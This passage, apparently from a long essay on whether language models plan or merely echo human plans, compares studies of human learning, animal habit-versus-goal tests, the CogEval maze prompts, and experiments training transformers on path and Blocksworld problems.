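People learn to plan partly by copying other people's plans. A novice cook follows recipes for months before she can organise a dinner for eight. When she notices that two dishes need the oven at once and starts one of them earlier, nobody thinks she is repeating a recipe. If people can become planners this way, then learning from human plans doesn't by itself mean that a language model only echoes them.

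The argument shows only that the origin of an ability doesn't settle what the ability is. It doesn't show that models have moved from copying to working things out, as the cook did. A parrot and a child can learn the same word from the same person, but the child goes on to use it in sentences of her own. We credit the cook with planning because she handled a clash that no recipe mentioned, and we could credit a model for the same reason if it handled a problem that its examples didn't cover.

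The argument also takes for granted that people do get beyond their examples. Psychologists have tested this for decades, and quite often people don't.

### Worked examples

A worked example is a problem printed with its step-by-step solution. In a classroom, it is the closest thing to the plans in a model's training text. In a 1985 paper on learning algebra, Sweller and Cooper compared students who studied worked examples with students who solved ordinary problems. Studying the examples took less time, and those students then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, they took about half as long and made a fifth as many errors when study time was held equal.

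The examples helped only with problems that had exactly the same structure. Even modest changes removed the benefit, according to Matuschak. If a language model behaved like this, its critics would say it had stored a template and was filling in the blanks. Sweller and Cooper drew a similar conclusion about their students. They thought that a novice's knowledge of algebra consists of a limited number of schemas, or patterns for particular kinds of problem, and that general rules may emerge only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems.

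People who work problems out for themselves don't always learn a general rule either. *Story of a Research Program* (Sweller, 2016) describes an experiment in which undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. Alternating the two moves solved every problem, and only the number of repetitions varied. Most students solved the problems without much trouble, but very few noticed the pattern. They were using means-ends analysis, which involves comparing the present number with the target, picking a move that reduces the difference, and repeating. Sweller thinks this took up so much working memory that none was left for learning.

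People are no easier to classify than Sokoban networks, and the two views of planning described earlier lead to opposite conclusions about these students. If planning means search, the students were planning. If the experimenter had told a student the rule, she would not have been planning in this sense, although she could have solved problems of any length. If planning means having a reliable and general method, only the student who had been told the rule would qualify.

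### Supplying the missing reasons

Published plans usually leave out the search that produced them, and worked examples tend to leave out the reasons for each step. One physics textbook shows a block hanging from three strings that meet at a knot, and asks for the forces in the strings. The solution begins by treating the knot as the body that the forces act on, but doesn't explain why it uses the knot rather than the block. In planning terms, the example lists the actions but omits their preconditions.

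In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues studied what students do about such gaps. Eight students who had taken no college physics learned mechanics from this textbook in a laboratory, each spending between 8 and 29 hours over several weeks. When they reached Newton's laws, they studied three worked examples and said aloud what they were thinking after each line. Then they solved 12 problems modelled closely on the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter. The researchers compared what the four highest scorers and the four lowest scorers had said while studying.

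| Average per student | Better four | Worse four |
|---|---|---|
| Score on problems like the examples | 96% | 62% |
| Score on end-of-chapter problems | 68% | 30% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Comments on each example | 51 | 18 |
| Comments explaining the physics | 15.9 | 4.3 |

Almost all of the better students' explanations added something the page left out, such as when a step applies, what follows from it, or what it is for. In one example, a block rests on a slope and the solution tilts the diagram's axes to match. One of the better students said this was a wise choice because most of the forces would then already lie along an axis and wouldn't need to be split into components. About a third of the worse students' explanations only restated the diagram in words. When those students solved problems, they went back to the examples and relied heavily on them.

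The two groups had shown the same knowledge before they saw the examples. When the students stated Newton's three laws in their own words, both groups mentioned an average of 5.5 of the 12 points that the researchers were looking for. So the same text and examples left some students with a method and others with a set of steps to imitate. If that can happen to people, we can't tell from a model's training text which of the two the model has acquired.

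The study had eight students, and the researchers sorted them only after seeing their scores, so we can't conclude that explaining the steps caused the better results. Perhaps abler or keener students both explain more and score higher. Chi and colleagues also argue, independently of these results, that success on very similar problems is the weakest sign of understanding, because a student can often solve them by substituting new values into the old solution. Kambhampati makes the same complaint about tests of language models that they made about undergraduates in the 1980s.

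### The general and the tumour

Some problems share a solution but look nothing alike. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 4 of 50 students who saw the puzzle on its own found this solution.

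Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads leading to it from all sides are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might contain a hint, 76% of the students who had read it proposed converging rays, including some who gave only part of the idea. People can take a plan from one setting, reduce it to its main idea and apply that idea in another.

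People seldom apply a plan from an example to a new problem without being told to. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they believed was a memory test, took a short break, and then received the tumour puzzle. Twelve students also read a one-sentence hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it, and two of those said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so most of the students without the hint knew the plan but didn't see that it applied.

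The details of the story also mattered. In another version, the general divides his troops and sends them down the roads as before, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Only the last sentence of the paragraph describing his solution differed. After reading this version, 49% of students proposed the converging rays, compared with 76% for the attack version. Gick and Holyoak also cite earlier work on puzzles that take many moves. People who had solved one river-crossing puzzle did no better on a second with a matching structure unless the experimenter explained how the two corresponded. Practice did help people who moved between differently worded versions of the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with discs and pegs.

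These results matter for one of the main arguments against language models. Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 was matching patterns, partly because it failed when they renamed the actions in Blocksworld. They said that reasoning "should be robust to name change", but human reasoning isn't very robust to a change of story. If failing to transfer a plan to an unfamiliar setting proved that someone was only echoing, we would have to conclude that most of Gick and Holyoak's students were only echoing, including many who solved the puzzle as soon as they got the hint.

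This defence is limited because the two tasks require different things. The tumour puzzle requires a single insight, which the student has to find somewhere. A Blocksworld problem includes all its rules, whatever words it uses for them, so a solver can apply them without being reminded of anything. A person with a pencil and enough patience could solve the renamed version by checking each action against the list. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their human participants only the ordinary version, so their study doesn't show how many people would have had the patience to do this.

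Gick and Holyoak also found people doing something close to echoing. They asked 45 students to suggest ways for the general to take the fortress, and then gave them the tumour puzzle. Of the 24 who had suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21. Spreading the rays out wouldn't work, because rays that arrive along one path have the same effect on the healthy tissue as on the tumour, however long the treatment takes. The students had been told to write down every idea, so some of them may not have believed in this one. Still, the students evidently drew on their earlier plan whether or not it fitted the new puzzle.

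### People on Blocksworld

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, drawn at random from the 600 they were using to test language models. The participants read the same description of the rules as the models and saw one solved example. Of the 50, 39 produced a valid plan, and 35 of those found the shortest plan, although nobody had asked them to.

GPT-4, also with one solved example, solved 206 of the 600 problems, or 34%. The researchers took the gap between this and the human result as confirmation that language models couldn't plan even in a simple domain. The comparison was fair for its day, but the human baseline was lower than people sometimes assume. 11 of the 50 participants failed on a problem with at most five blocks, and with so few people the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. We wouldn't conclude that those 11 people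 can't plan. They may have misread a rule or stopped paying attention, and we allow for that because we know they plan well elsewhere.

The short plans suggest that most participants were doing something better than always clearing the table first, which sometimes takes needless steps. But they weren't necessarily searching, because with so few blocks, Gupta and Nau's procedure for avoiding needless moves will usually produce a shortest plan.

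Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 48 participants a plan written by GPT-4 that they could copy, while another 49 worked unaided. The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or how hard the task felt. Three people accepted a faulty suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their own answer. Most of the group evidently checked the suggestion or ignored it.

### Acting and reading

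A critic can still reply that people and models learn too differently for the comparison to mean much. One difference is that people act and see what happens, as the cook did when a sauce burnt. A model trained only to continue text has never carried out a plan, so it can't have learned from its own plans going wrong.

Acting helped students less in these experiments than one might expect. The students with the number puzzle could see the result of every move, yet they missed a rule they could have learned from one sentence. Sweller and Cooper's students learned more from reading solutions than from finding their own. But all these students had lived among solid objects for many years before the experiments, and having held a heavy bag on a string helps a person understand a textbook line about a hanging block. The experiments show that people with that background can learn a method by reading,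 but they can't show that reading would be enough without it.

Models now also learn from consequences of a kind, through reinforcement learning. Even after its training had finished, GPT-4 could make some use of feedback on its errors. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that it had failed, checked its plans with the validator VAL, and reported the errors back to it for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of them, after an average of about four rounds. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since the problems had only five blocks and GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each. Unlike the cook, GPT-4 retained nothing from the experience, because the corrections were added to its prompt and didn't change the model itself.

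### How many examples it takes

People also need far fewer examples. Chi and colleagues' better students learned a usable method from three examples. Participants in the Blocksworld study saw one, and 78% of them succeeded, while GPT-3 had a 20% success rate after fine-tuning on 1,000.

That comparison somewhat favors people, because they brought a lifetime of learning to the experiment. It is fairer to compare the model's original training with a human upbringing, and the one example in the prompt with the one example on the participant's screen. The difference is still enormous. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, while someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 137,000 years to hear a trillion words.

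Someone who needs a great deal of practice can still learn, as a slow pupil does who eventually masters long division. But the number of examples affects how much a correct answer tells us. A person who solves a Blocksworld problem after seeing only one other can hardly be remembering the answer. A model may have been trained on hundreds of solutions, so the same correct plan is much weaker evidence that it can plan. This is why people who test models work hard to invent unpublished problems, while a psychologist can usually take one from a textbook.

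### Finding new means

People can invent new ways to reach a goal when the usual ones aren't available. It isn't obvious that a system trained to continue human text would do so, and if it wouldn't, that would be the most important difference between people and models.

People invent less than we like to think. Only 8% of students thought of the converging rays unaided, and some human inventions are borrowed. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants said he got the answer from an advertisement about mending expensive light bulbs, in which lasers enter the glass from all angles and fuse the broken filament where they meet. He had also read the fortress story, so the experimenters couldn't tell which had prompted him. Either way, he adapted a plan he had read, and it seems unreasonable to deny that he was thinking.

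Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Structured, flexible, and robust*, tested invention more directly by taking away the obvious means. They wrote 28 goals, ranging from washing dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof, and collected ten plans for each from people recruited online. Then they listed the objects in those plans. A second group had to plan for the same goals without the most common object, and a third group without any object on the list. For example, if everyone in the first group washed the dishes with soap and a sponge, the third group could use neither. In a parallel experiment, people explained odd events. In all, 240 people took part, and GPT-3 answered the same prompts after seeing a dozen sample goals with plans written by people.

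Another 393 people then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which came from the model. They preferred the human plans under all three conditions, and the gap widened as the researchers banned more objects, because GPT-3's ratings clearly fell while the human ratings barely changed. Unusual goals also lowered GPT-3's ratings more than people's. Some of GPT-3's plans and explanations ignored how materials behave, such as the claim that grass doesn't absorb water because it isn't made of water. We would expect these results from a system that retrieves plans, since it would do best on problems many people have written about and worse as the familiar answers are ruled out.

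The raters judged whether a plan sounded good, but nobody carried the plans out. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues used a simulated world of stacked household objects, in which a program could carry out each plan. They made the task harder by adding unusual objects to the goal. GPT-Neo, a smaller model of the same type, solved none of the problems in the hardest condition. Results were much better when a language model only translated each goal into PDDL and a classical planner did the planning.

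GPT-3 was a weak planner. Given one example to follow, it solved 6 of Valmeekam and colleagues' 600 Blocksworld problems. Its poor improvising is therefore unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about reasoning models that now rival specialised planning software. The OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026 can't have copied the whole solution from anyone, though it may have put it together from familiar steps, as the man with the light bulb did. Collins and colleagues published their prompts and code, so anyone could repeat their test on a current model, but a fair test would need new goals and a new list of forbidden objects, because the originals have been online since 2022 and may be in the model's training data.

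## How is planning told from habit in animals and people?

A hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops, and the rat eats it. Pressing was sensible, but we can't tell whether the rat did it to get the pellet or out of a habit formed in that box. Psychologists have studied this problem for about a century, using subjects that can't explain why they act, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their tests.

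*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of the animal research, defines a goal-directed action as one an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory. A habit may lead to the same goal, but the animal performs it more automatically, without the goal in mind. A habit is therefore a crude learned policy that depends on the situation but not on the goal.

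Planning and habit produce the same behaviour as long as nothing changes. To tell them apart, an experimenter changes one fact that would affect a plan but not a habit, then tests the subject before it can practise under the new conditions. Suppose a commuter hears at breakfast that a bridge has closed. If she plans her route, she'll turn off before the river that morning, but if she drives by habit, she'll end up at the barrier, perhaps for several mornings. By the end of the week she'll avoid the bridge either way, so only the first morning shows whether she planned.

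### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson applied this idea to rats. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made one group ill after eating the food they had worked for, and the other group ill after eating the free food, so only the first group had reason to dislike what the lever produced. When the rats could press the lever again, with no food coming, the first group pressed less than the second.

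None of these rats had ever felt ill as a result of pressing the lever. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now nasty. The experimenters withheld the food during the test because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, delivering it would have let the rats learn directly that pressing now led to nasty food.

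The same rat can fail the test later. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training went on pressing after the experimenters had spoiled the food. Many other studies found no habit even after extensive training. Still, Adams's result means that a devaluation test classifies a particular behaviour at a particular time, so we can't use it to sort animals into planners and creatures of habit. The question "Can language models plan?" may be too coarse for the same reason.

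The rats also had only one action and one outcome to consider, so passing the test shows that the goal mattered to them, but not that they could put several steps in order.

### Moving the walls

A detour test changes what the subject's actions lead to but, unlike devaluation, doesn't change what the subject wants. The psychologist Edward Tolman used mazes for this because he thought rats learned the layout of a maze and not just a chain of turns. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) summarises his latent-learning experiments, in which rats that had explored a maze without any reward quickly found the shortest route once there was food in it. The rats had learned the layout before they had any use for it, and Tolman called this kind of knowledge a cognitive map.

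Tolman and Honzik's detour maze had a short, a medium and a long route to the food. The short and medium routes shared their last stretch. The rats came to prefer the short route, with the medium one second and the long one last. When the experimenters blocked the short route near its start, the rats backed out and took the medium one. The experimenters then moved the block to the shared stretch. A rat with a ranked set of habits should still have tried the medium route next and run into the same block, but most of the rats went straight to the long route.

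The evidence on shortcuts is weaker. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats a roundabout path to food, then closed it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out. The most popular path pointed close to where the food had been, but only about a third of the rats took it. A lamp also shone near the food during training, so those rats may have been heading for the light.

### A rare event in a choice task

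Experiments on people need a gentler method. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a computer task that repeats a small version of the test 201 times. On each trial, a participant chose between two symbols, Left and Right. Left led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and Right did the reverse. (The names and colours here are only for illustration.) Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

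Suppose someone picks Left, which rarely leads to blue, but lands on blue and wins. If they go by reinforcement, they will pick Left again because it led to a win. If they use the layout of the task, they will think that blue is now worth visiting and that Right is the better way to get there.

We can put numbers on this. Let Q be the reinforcement learner's value for a first choice, r the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, this learner updates only the choice it made:

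Q(Left) ← Q(Left) + α(r − Q(Left)).

The planner updates the value V of the screen where it won or lost, then works out what each first choice is worth:

V(Left) = 0.7 V(pink) + 0.3 V(blue)

V(Right) = 0.3 V(pink) + 0.7 V(blue).

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5, so a win raises a value to 0.75 and a loss lowers it to 0.25. For simplicity, each screen has one decent option, which the person picks, and one that is almost worthless.

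| After choosing Left | Reinforcement: Left, Right | Next choice | Planner: Left, Right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | 0.75, 0.50 | Left | 0.675, 0.575 | Left |
| Blue (rare), win | 0.75, 0.50 | Left | 0.575, 0.675 | Right |
| Pink (common), loss | 0.25, 0.50 | Right | 0.325, 0.425 | Right |
| Blue (rare), loss | 0.25, 0.50 | Right | 0.425, 0.325 | Left |

The two learners disagree only after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues' 17 participants behaved like a mixture of both. They tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded, but their choices also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The reward effect was reliably present in 14 people and the planner's pattern in 10. When the researchers fitted a blend of the two learners to each person's choices, the typical weights were 61% for reinforcement and 39% for planning.

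Adults leaned towards habit even in such a small problem, but they had little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning earns little extra reward in the original version of the task. Planning also takes effort. People plan less in the task when their working memory is overloaded, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026).

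The two-step task has a weakness that Adams and Dickinson's experiment doesn't. The rats met the changed fact once, while Daw and colleagues' participants met rare transitions dozens of times over 201 trials. With that much repetition, a person could learn "switch after an unusual win" as a habit. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed with simulations in 2015 that more elaborate habits can also look like planning in tasks like this.

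### What the ravens did

One experiment on ravens left out the changed fact, and researchers dispute what it shows. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to open a box of food with a particular tool, and to swap a token with a person for food. They then took the box away and let each bird choose one object from a tray. The ravens usually chose the tool, kept it, and used it when the box came back, in some tests 17 hours later. They did much the same with the token. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for events they can't currently see.

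Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tried to reproduce the same behaviour without planning. He simulated the raven study and an earlier one on apes, using a model that learns only by association. In training, the tool repeatedly leads to food, so the tool itself acquires value. When the tray appears, the simulated bird takes the most valuable object on it without considering the future. When the box returns, seeing the box and the tool together triggers the response the bird learned in training. The simulations followed the main patterns in both studies, and Lind concluded that association could account for all of the behaviour.

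His model shows that these experiments can't rule out this explanation, but it doesn't prove that ravens work this way. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study from the other side of the debate in which chimpanzees and orangutans saved a token to trade later, acknowledges that the apes may have picked the token because training had made it such a heavily rewarded object. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* still listed raven planning as a matter of debate in 2020. It also points out that inexperienced chicks can get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want, which is hard to explain by past rewards. This is a good argument against explaining all behavior by association, but it doesn't show whether the ravens were planning.

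A devaluation test would separate the two accounts better than longer delays. Researchers would train each raven equally often with two tools, a stone that opens a box of meat and a stick that opens a box of egg. They would then put the tools away, let the bird eat meat until it wanted no more, and offer it one choice between the stone and the stick. A bird that chooses by the value each tool built up in training would have no reason to prefer either, while a bird that is thinking about what it will get would take the stick. A richer theory of association could also explain this choice by linking the stone to meat in particular. But a bird that picks a tool because it leads to a specific food the bird wants now is at least close to making a one-step plan.

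### CogEval

Momennejad and colleagues turned tests of this kind into text and gave them to eight language models, including GPT-4. Their method, CogEval, requires many variants of each task and repeated runs. In one prompt, the reader starts in a lobby. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, where a chest holds $50, so room 2 is the better choice. The prompt then puts the reader directly in room 3, and they go on to room 5 and find $100 in the chest, while room 6 still has $50. The right choice from the lobby is now room 1, although the reader has never walked from room 1 to the $100. Other versions rewired the doors, blocked the usual route or added a shortcut.

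GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, but 0.67 after a change of reward, 0.60 after the doors changed, 0.55 on detours and 0.56 on shortcuts. The lower scores are hard to interpret because guessing between two possible rooms is right half the time. Its failures on larger maps are more informative. When the rooms formed dense clusters and the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 attempts at temperature zero, and in no more than 10% at higher temperatures. Its routes went through doors that didn't exist or in circles. Yet the models could correctly list which rooms were connected. Kambhampati described this gap between having the relevant knowledge and assembling it into a plan.

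Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no planning ability "out of the box". They thought the small maps were easier because the prompt spelled out every complete route, so a model only had to change one step of a route it had just read. That seems plausible, but failing doesn't prove that a model is acting from habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may pursue a goal and still fail consistently because it lacks some ability. Also, when the prompt encouraged GPT-4 to reason in steps, it scored perfectly on one kind of shortcut, though only 0.50 on another.

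### Later tests

Current models do far better in simulated mazes. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave 13 language models text versions of nine standard rodent experiments without telling them the goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with roughly 79% for real rodents and 38% for random moves. The rodent figure is an estimate from published learning curves, and each model's score is its best across three ways of drawing the maze. More importantly for planning, the tasks measure how well a model discovers what earns a reward, and they include no devaluation or detour test. In the water maze, real rodents have to learn where a hidden platform is, but the models' text map shows the platform as a symbol.

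*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) included the two-step task in a set of 24, mainly to test models that decide at once without writing any reasoning. Nine models earned between 0.49 and 0.55 per trial, where choosing at random earns 0.50. Planning hardly raises the reward in this task, so these totals are poor evidence for or against planning. Each model's choices after the rare transitions would be a better measure.

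A model could show the planner's pattern without planning if it had learned the pattern from people. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments, including the two-step task. If it switches to Right after an unusual win on Left, it may be repeating what participants did. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, an agent that does the task itself needs a way to learn values from feedback, a way to use the layout to evaluate the first choice, and a memory that connects the choice to the outcome. A good match with human choices doesn't establish that a model has any of these.

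### When the subject can read

Unlike rats, language models have probably been trained on Tolman's work and on decades of textbooks that explain what a clever rat would do. To guard against recall, Momennejad and colleagues based their prompts on experiments that used pictures and videos, and checked that GPT-4 couldn't redraw the maps from the original papers. That makes word-for-word recall of the answers unlikely, but a model could still have absorbed the general lesson that the right answer changes when the treasure in a story is moved.

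A model also receives the changed fact differently from a rat. Adams and Dickinson's rats had to combine two memories from separate occasions. The CogEval prompt puts the old facts, the new fact and the question within a few lines of each other, and the mention of $100 in a chest is a strong hint that the chest matters. Much of the rats' difficulty was in noticing that what they had learned in one place was relevant in another, and most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed at the same step.

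Perhaps the biggest difference between the rat experiment and the six-room story is that the story's prompt never creates a habit. The rats had pressed the lever many times before anyone spoiled the food, so they had a chance to form one. In the story, the reader visits each chest only once before the change. A model that then picks the wrong room isn't repeating a habit, and may just have mixed up the doors.

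Researchers can get closer to the original experiments by training a model on the facts. *Latent learning* (2025) describes agents that learn to find 15 objects in a maze while passing five others that are never the target. In the test, the agents must go to one of those five, as Tolman's rats had to go to the food when it appeared. The paper argues that systems trained this way tend to do badly at such tests, and that letting them retrieve past episodes helps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a detour test by Vafa and colleagues on a model that predicted routes through city streets. The model's performance collapsed when they forced it onto valid but unlikely detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible roads.

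Researchers can also change the fact inside the model. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and then replaced part of the stored internal activity with activity from a text about another family. The models answered as if Eve, from the other family, had taken Beth's place as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could infer the unstated relationships, even when the names were random letters. They mostly stored each link separately and joined the links when a question required it. This is evidence of something like a small cognitive map, which Momennejad and colleagues had doubted that the models of 2023 had. But the task involves only three people and two links, and it doesn't require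 choosing a route.

A language model's habits come from its training text, so a devaluation test could use those habits. The Sussman anomaly would suit this because its six-step solution has been in print for decades. The test would keep the usual starting position, with C on A and B on the table, but drop the requirement that A end up on B, so the only goal is to have B on C. Two actions would then be enough, picking up B and stacking it on C. A model that repeated the textbook solution would write all six actions, and a validator would accept them. Writing only two would show that the model's plan depends on the current goal, which is about as much as Adams and Dickinson showed for their rats.

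## What do models learn when they are trained on plans?

The companies behind the strongest language models don't publish their training text, so when GPT-5 writes a good plan, outsiders can't check which plans it was trained on. Some researchers therefore train smaller models on example plans they choose themselves. They then know what a model could have copied and can test it on a problem that the examples don't cover.

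In the simplest of these experiments, a plan is a path through a network. Each node stands for a state and each link for an action, and the model has to list the nodes that lead from a start to a goal. This leaves out much of real planning, but a computer can generate millions of these problems and check every answer.

### A star with five arms

One very easy path problem defeats ordinary next-token training, as Bachmann and Nagarajan found in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). In their path-star task, several separate arms lead out from a central start node. Here is an example with five arms, in which random numbers serve as the names of the nodes:

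| Arm | Nodes, from the start outwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 12, 87, 3, 64 |
| 2 | 50, 41, 9, 76, 20 |
| 3 | 50, 33, 58, 15, 92 |
| 4 | 50, 70, 28, 95, 6 |
| 5 | 50, 17, 44, 81, 39 |

Instead of this table, the model's prompt lists the 20 links in random order (58 to 15, 50 to 70, 44 to 81 and so on), then the start, 50, and the goal, 92. The model should answer 50, 33, 58, 15, 92. Every problem uses new numbers, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

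The easy method is to work backwards from 92. Only one link ends there, and it begins at 15. Only one link ends at 15, and it begins at 58, and so on back to the start. Reversing this sequence gives the path, and you never have to choose between arms.

Next-token training doesn't lead a model to this method. During training, the model predicts each node of the correct answer with all the earlier correct nodes in view, which is called teacher forcing. When it predicts 58, it already has 50 and 33, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 33. It can find 15 and then 92 the same way, without using the goal. This shortcut fails only for the first node after the start, because five links begin at 50. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

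In a test, the model isn't given the correct nodes. It picks one of the five arms at random and follows it to the end, so it is right about one time in five. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the larger GPT-2 and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 examples, and all of them did about as well as chance. When the researchers put a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to its end, whatever the goal was. The path goes wrong at the one step that requires looking ahead, and the later steps are almost perfect. This differs from the problem LeCun described, in which small mistakes accumulate over a long answer.

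More training doesn't fix the first step because, once the shortcut handles the other nodes, the first node is the only part of the answer left to learn from. To get it right, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and a method with one faulty stage does no better than guessing. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four stages, training would have to find the right one of 10,000 combinations with no sign of getting closer. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) finds the task at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Overlooking a single digit in that task also ruins the answer.

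### Changing the training

Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed the failure by having the model write the path backwards. The model then starts from the goal, and each node has only one possible predecessor. Even models with no previous training learned the task this way.

They also tried hiding the correct nodes during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. This worked only on some of the easier networks. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, counts five successes in 15 experiments. When it worked, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as we would expect if it was working backwards. More recent papers describe other fixes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports good results from training a model to predict its own next internal state, and *Looking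 beyond the next token* (2025) inserts later subgoals early in the training text.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to the next-token objective, since the same kind of network succeeds when the training changes. Frydenlund's experiments complicate this explanation. He trained models to predict only the first node, which leaves no shortcut to learn, and they still failed. He then kept each arm's links together and in order in the prompt, and put the start and goal before the links. With both changes, ordinary next-token training on five arms succeeded in all 11 runs. It succeeded in one of 11 with only the links in order, and never with only the start and goal first.

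So next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, at least when the prompt makes the arms easy to follow. But the networks it searched were small. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites another group's finding that transformers which learned to search small networks couldn't search larger ones, even when they wrote out the search.

Human plans have the same problem in a milder form. In the textbook solution to the Sussman anomaly, the last two steps are obvious after the first four, because only A is left to move. A model can predict much of such a plan without learning how the planner chose the first steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that something similar happens with stories, whose authors often decide on the ending before they write the beginning. Their task also doesn't let the model write out any working. A model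 that wrote the arm backwards before answering would be solving the easy version.

### One map, many journeys

The path-star task uses a new network for each problem. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers on many paths through one fixed network of 100 to 500 nodes, which is more like learning a city from a record of taxi rides. Each example gave a start, a goal and a valid path between them, and the tests used new start-goal pairs.

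The models did well as long as the network wasn't too big for them. When the researchers examined the weights of the trained models, they found two kinds of information. One was a record of links, meaning which nodes can come directly after which. The other was a record of reachable pairs, meaning which nodes had appeared on the way to which goals. To choose the next node k, the model in effect adds two scores:

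score(k) = link(current node, k) + reach(goal, k).

It favours a node that scores highly on both. This is a learned policy, and it can produce paths that weren't in the examples by combining links from different journeys.

The model fails when it has to join journeys end to end. Suppose five stations are numbered 1 to 5, and the examples contain a trip from 1 to 3 through 2 and a trip from 3 to 5 through 4. Someone who wants to go from 1 to 5 would join the trips at 3. At station 1, the model needs a next station that is linked to 1 and has appeared on the way to 5. The only station linked to 1 is 2, but no example passed through 2 on the way to 5, so no station qualifies. In the experiments, accuracy was usually much lower on pairs of stations like this, and larger transformers with six layers had the same difficulty.

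Training causes this because each example route to station 5 slightly lowers the scores of stations that never come next on the way there in the examples, including station 2. The model ends up giving low scores to steps that no example took, even when they lead to the destination.

Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified one-layer transformer, with each node represented by a single symbol and no description. They got similar results on Blocksworld, but they again represented each arrangement of blocks as one symbol, so a model couldn't use the rules to work out that an unfamiliar move was possible. An ordinary planning prompt states the rules. The ALPINE models also had to write the route immediately, while a person would probably try a few connections on the map first. Within these limits, though, the models were doing something between copying and planning. They produced routes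 that weren't in their training data, but they often couldn't combine two facts they had learned unless a training example had already combined them.

### Training on full planning problems

Other researchers have trained models on problems that include the rules, and early results looked impressive. The review *On Planning Through LLMs* describes two such models. Plansformer, a code model fine-tuned on plans, solved more than 80% of problems across six domains. PlanGPT, trained from scratch on about 63,000 problems per domain, solved more than 90% of problems in five domains, including Blocksworld. Both did far better than Valmeekam and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3.

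In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) objected that PlanGPT's training and test problems came from the same generator with the same settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They then tested it on problems that differed from the training set in several ways. In the table, a plan is legal if every action is allowed when its turn comes, whether or not the plan reaches the goal.

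| Test problems | Valid plans | Legal plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains, plans of 3 to 16 actions | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same domains, plans of 17 to 32 actions | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Two new domains | 0% | 20.1% |
| Two domains with misleading names | 0% | 0% |

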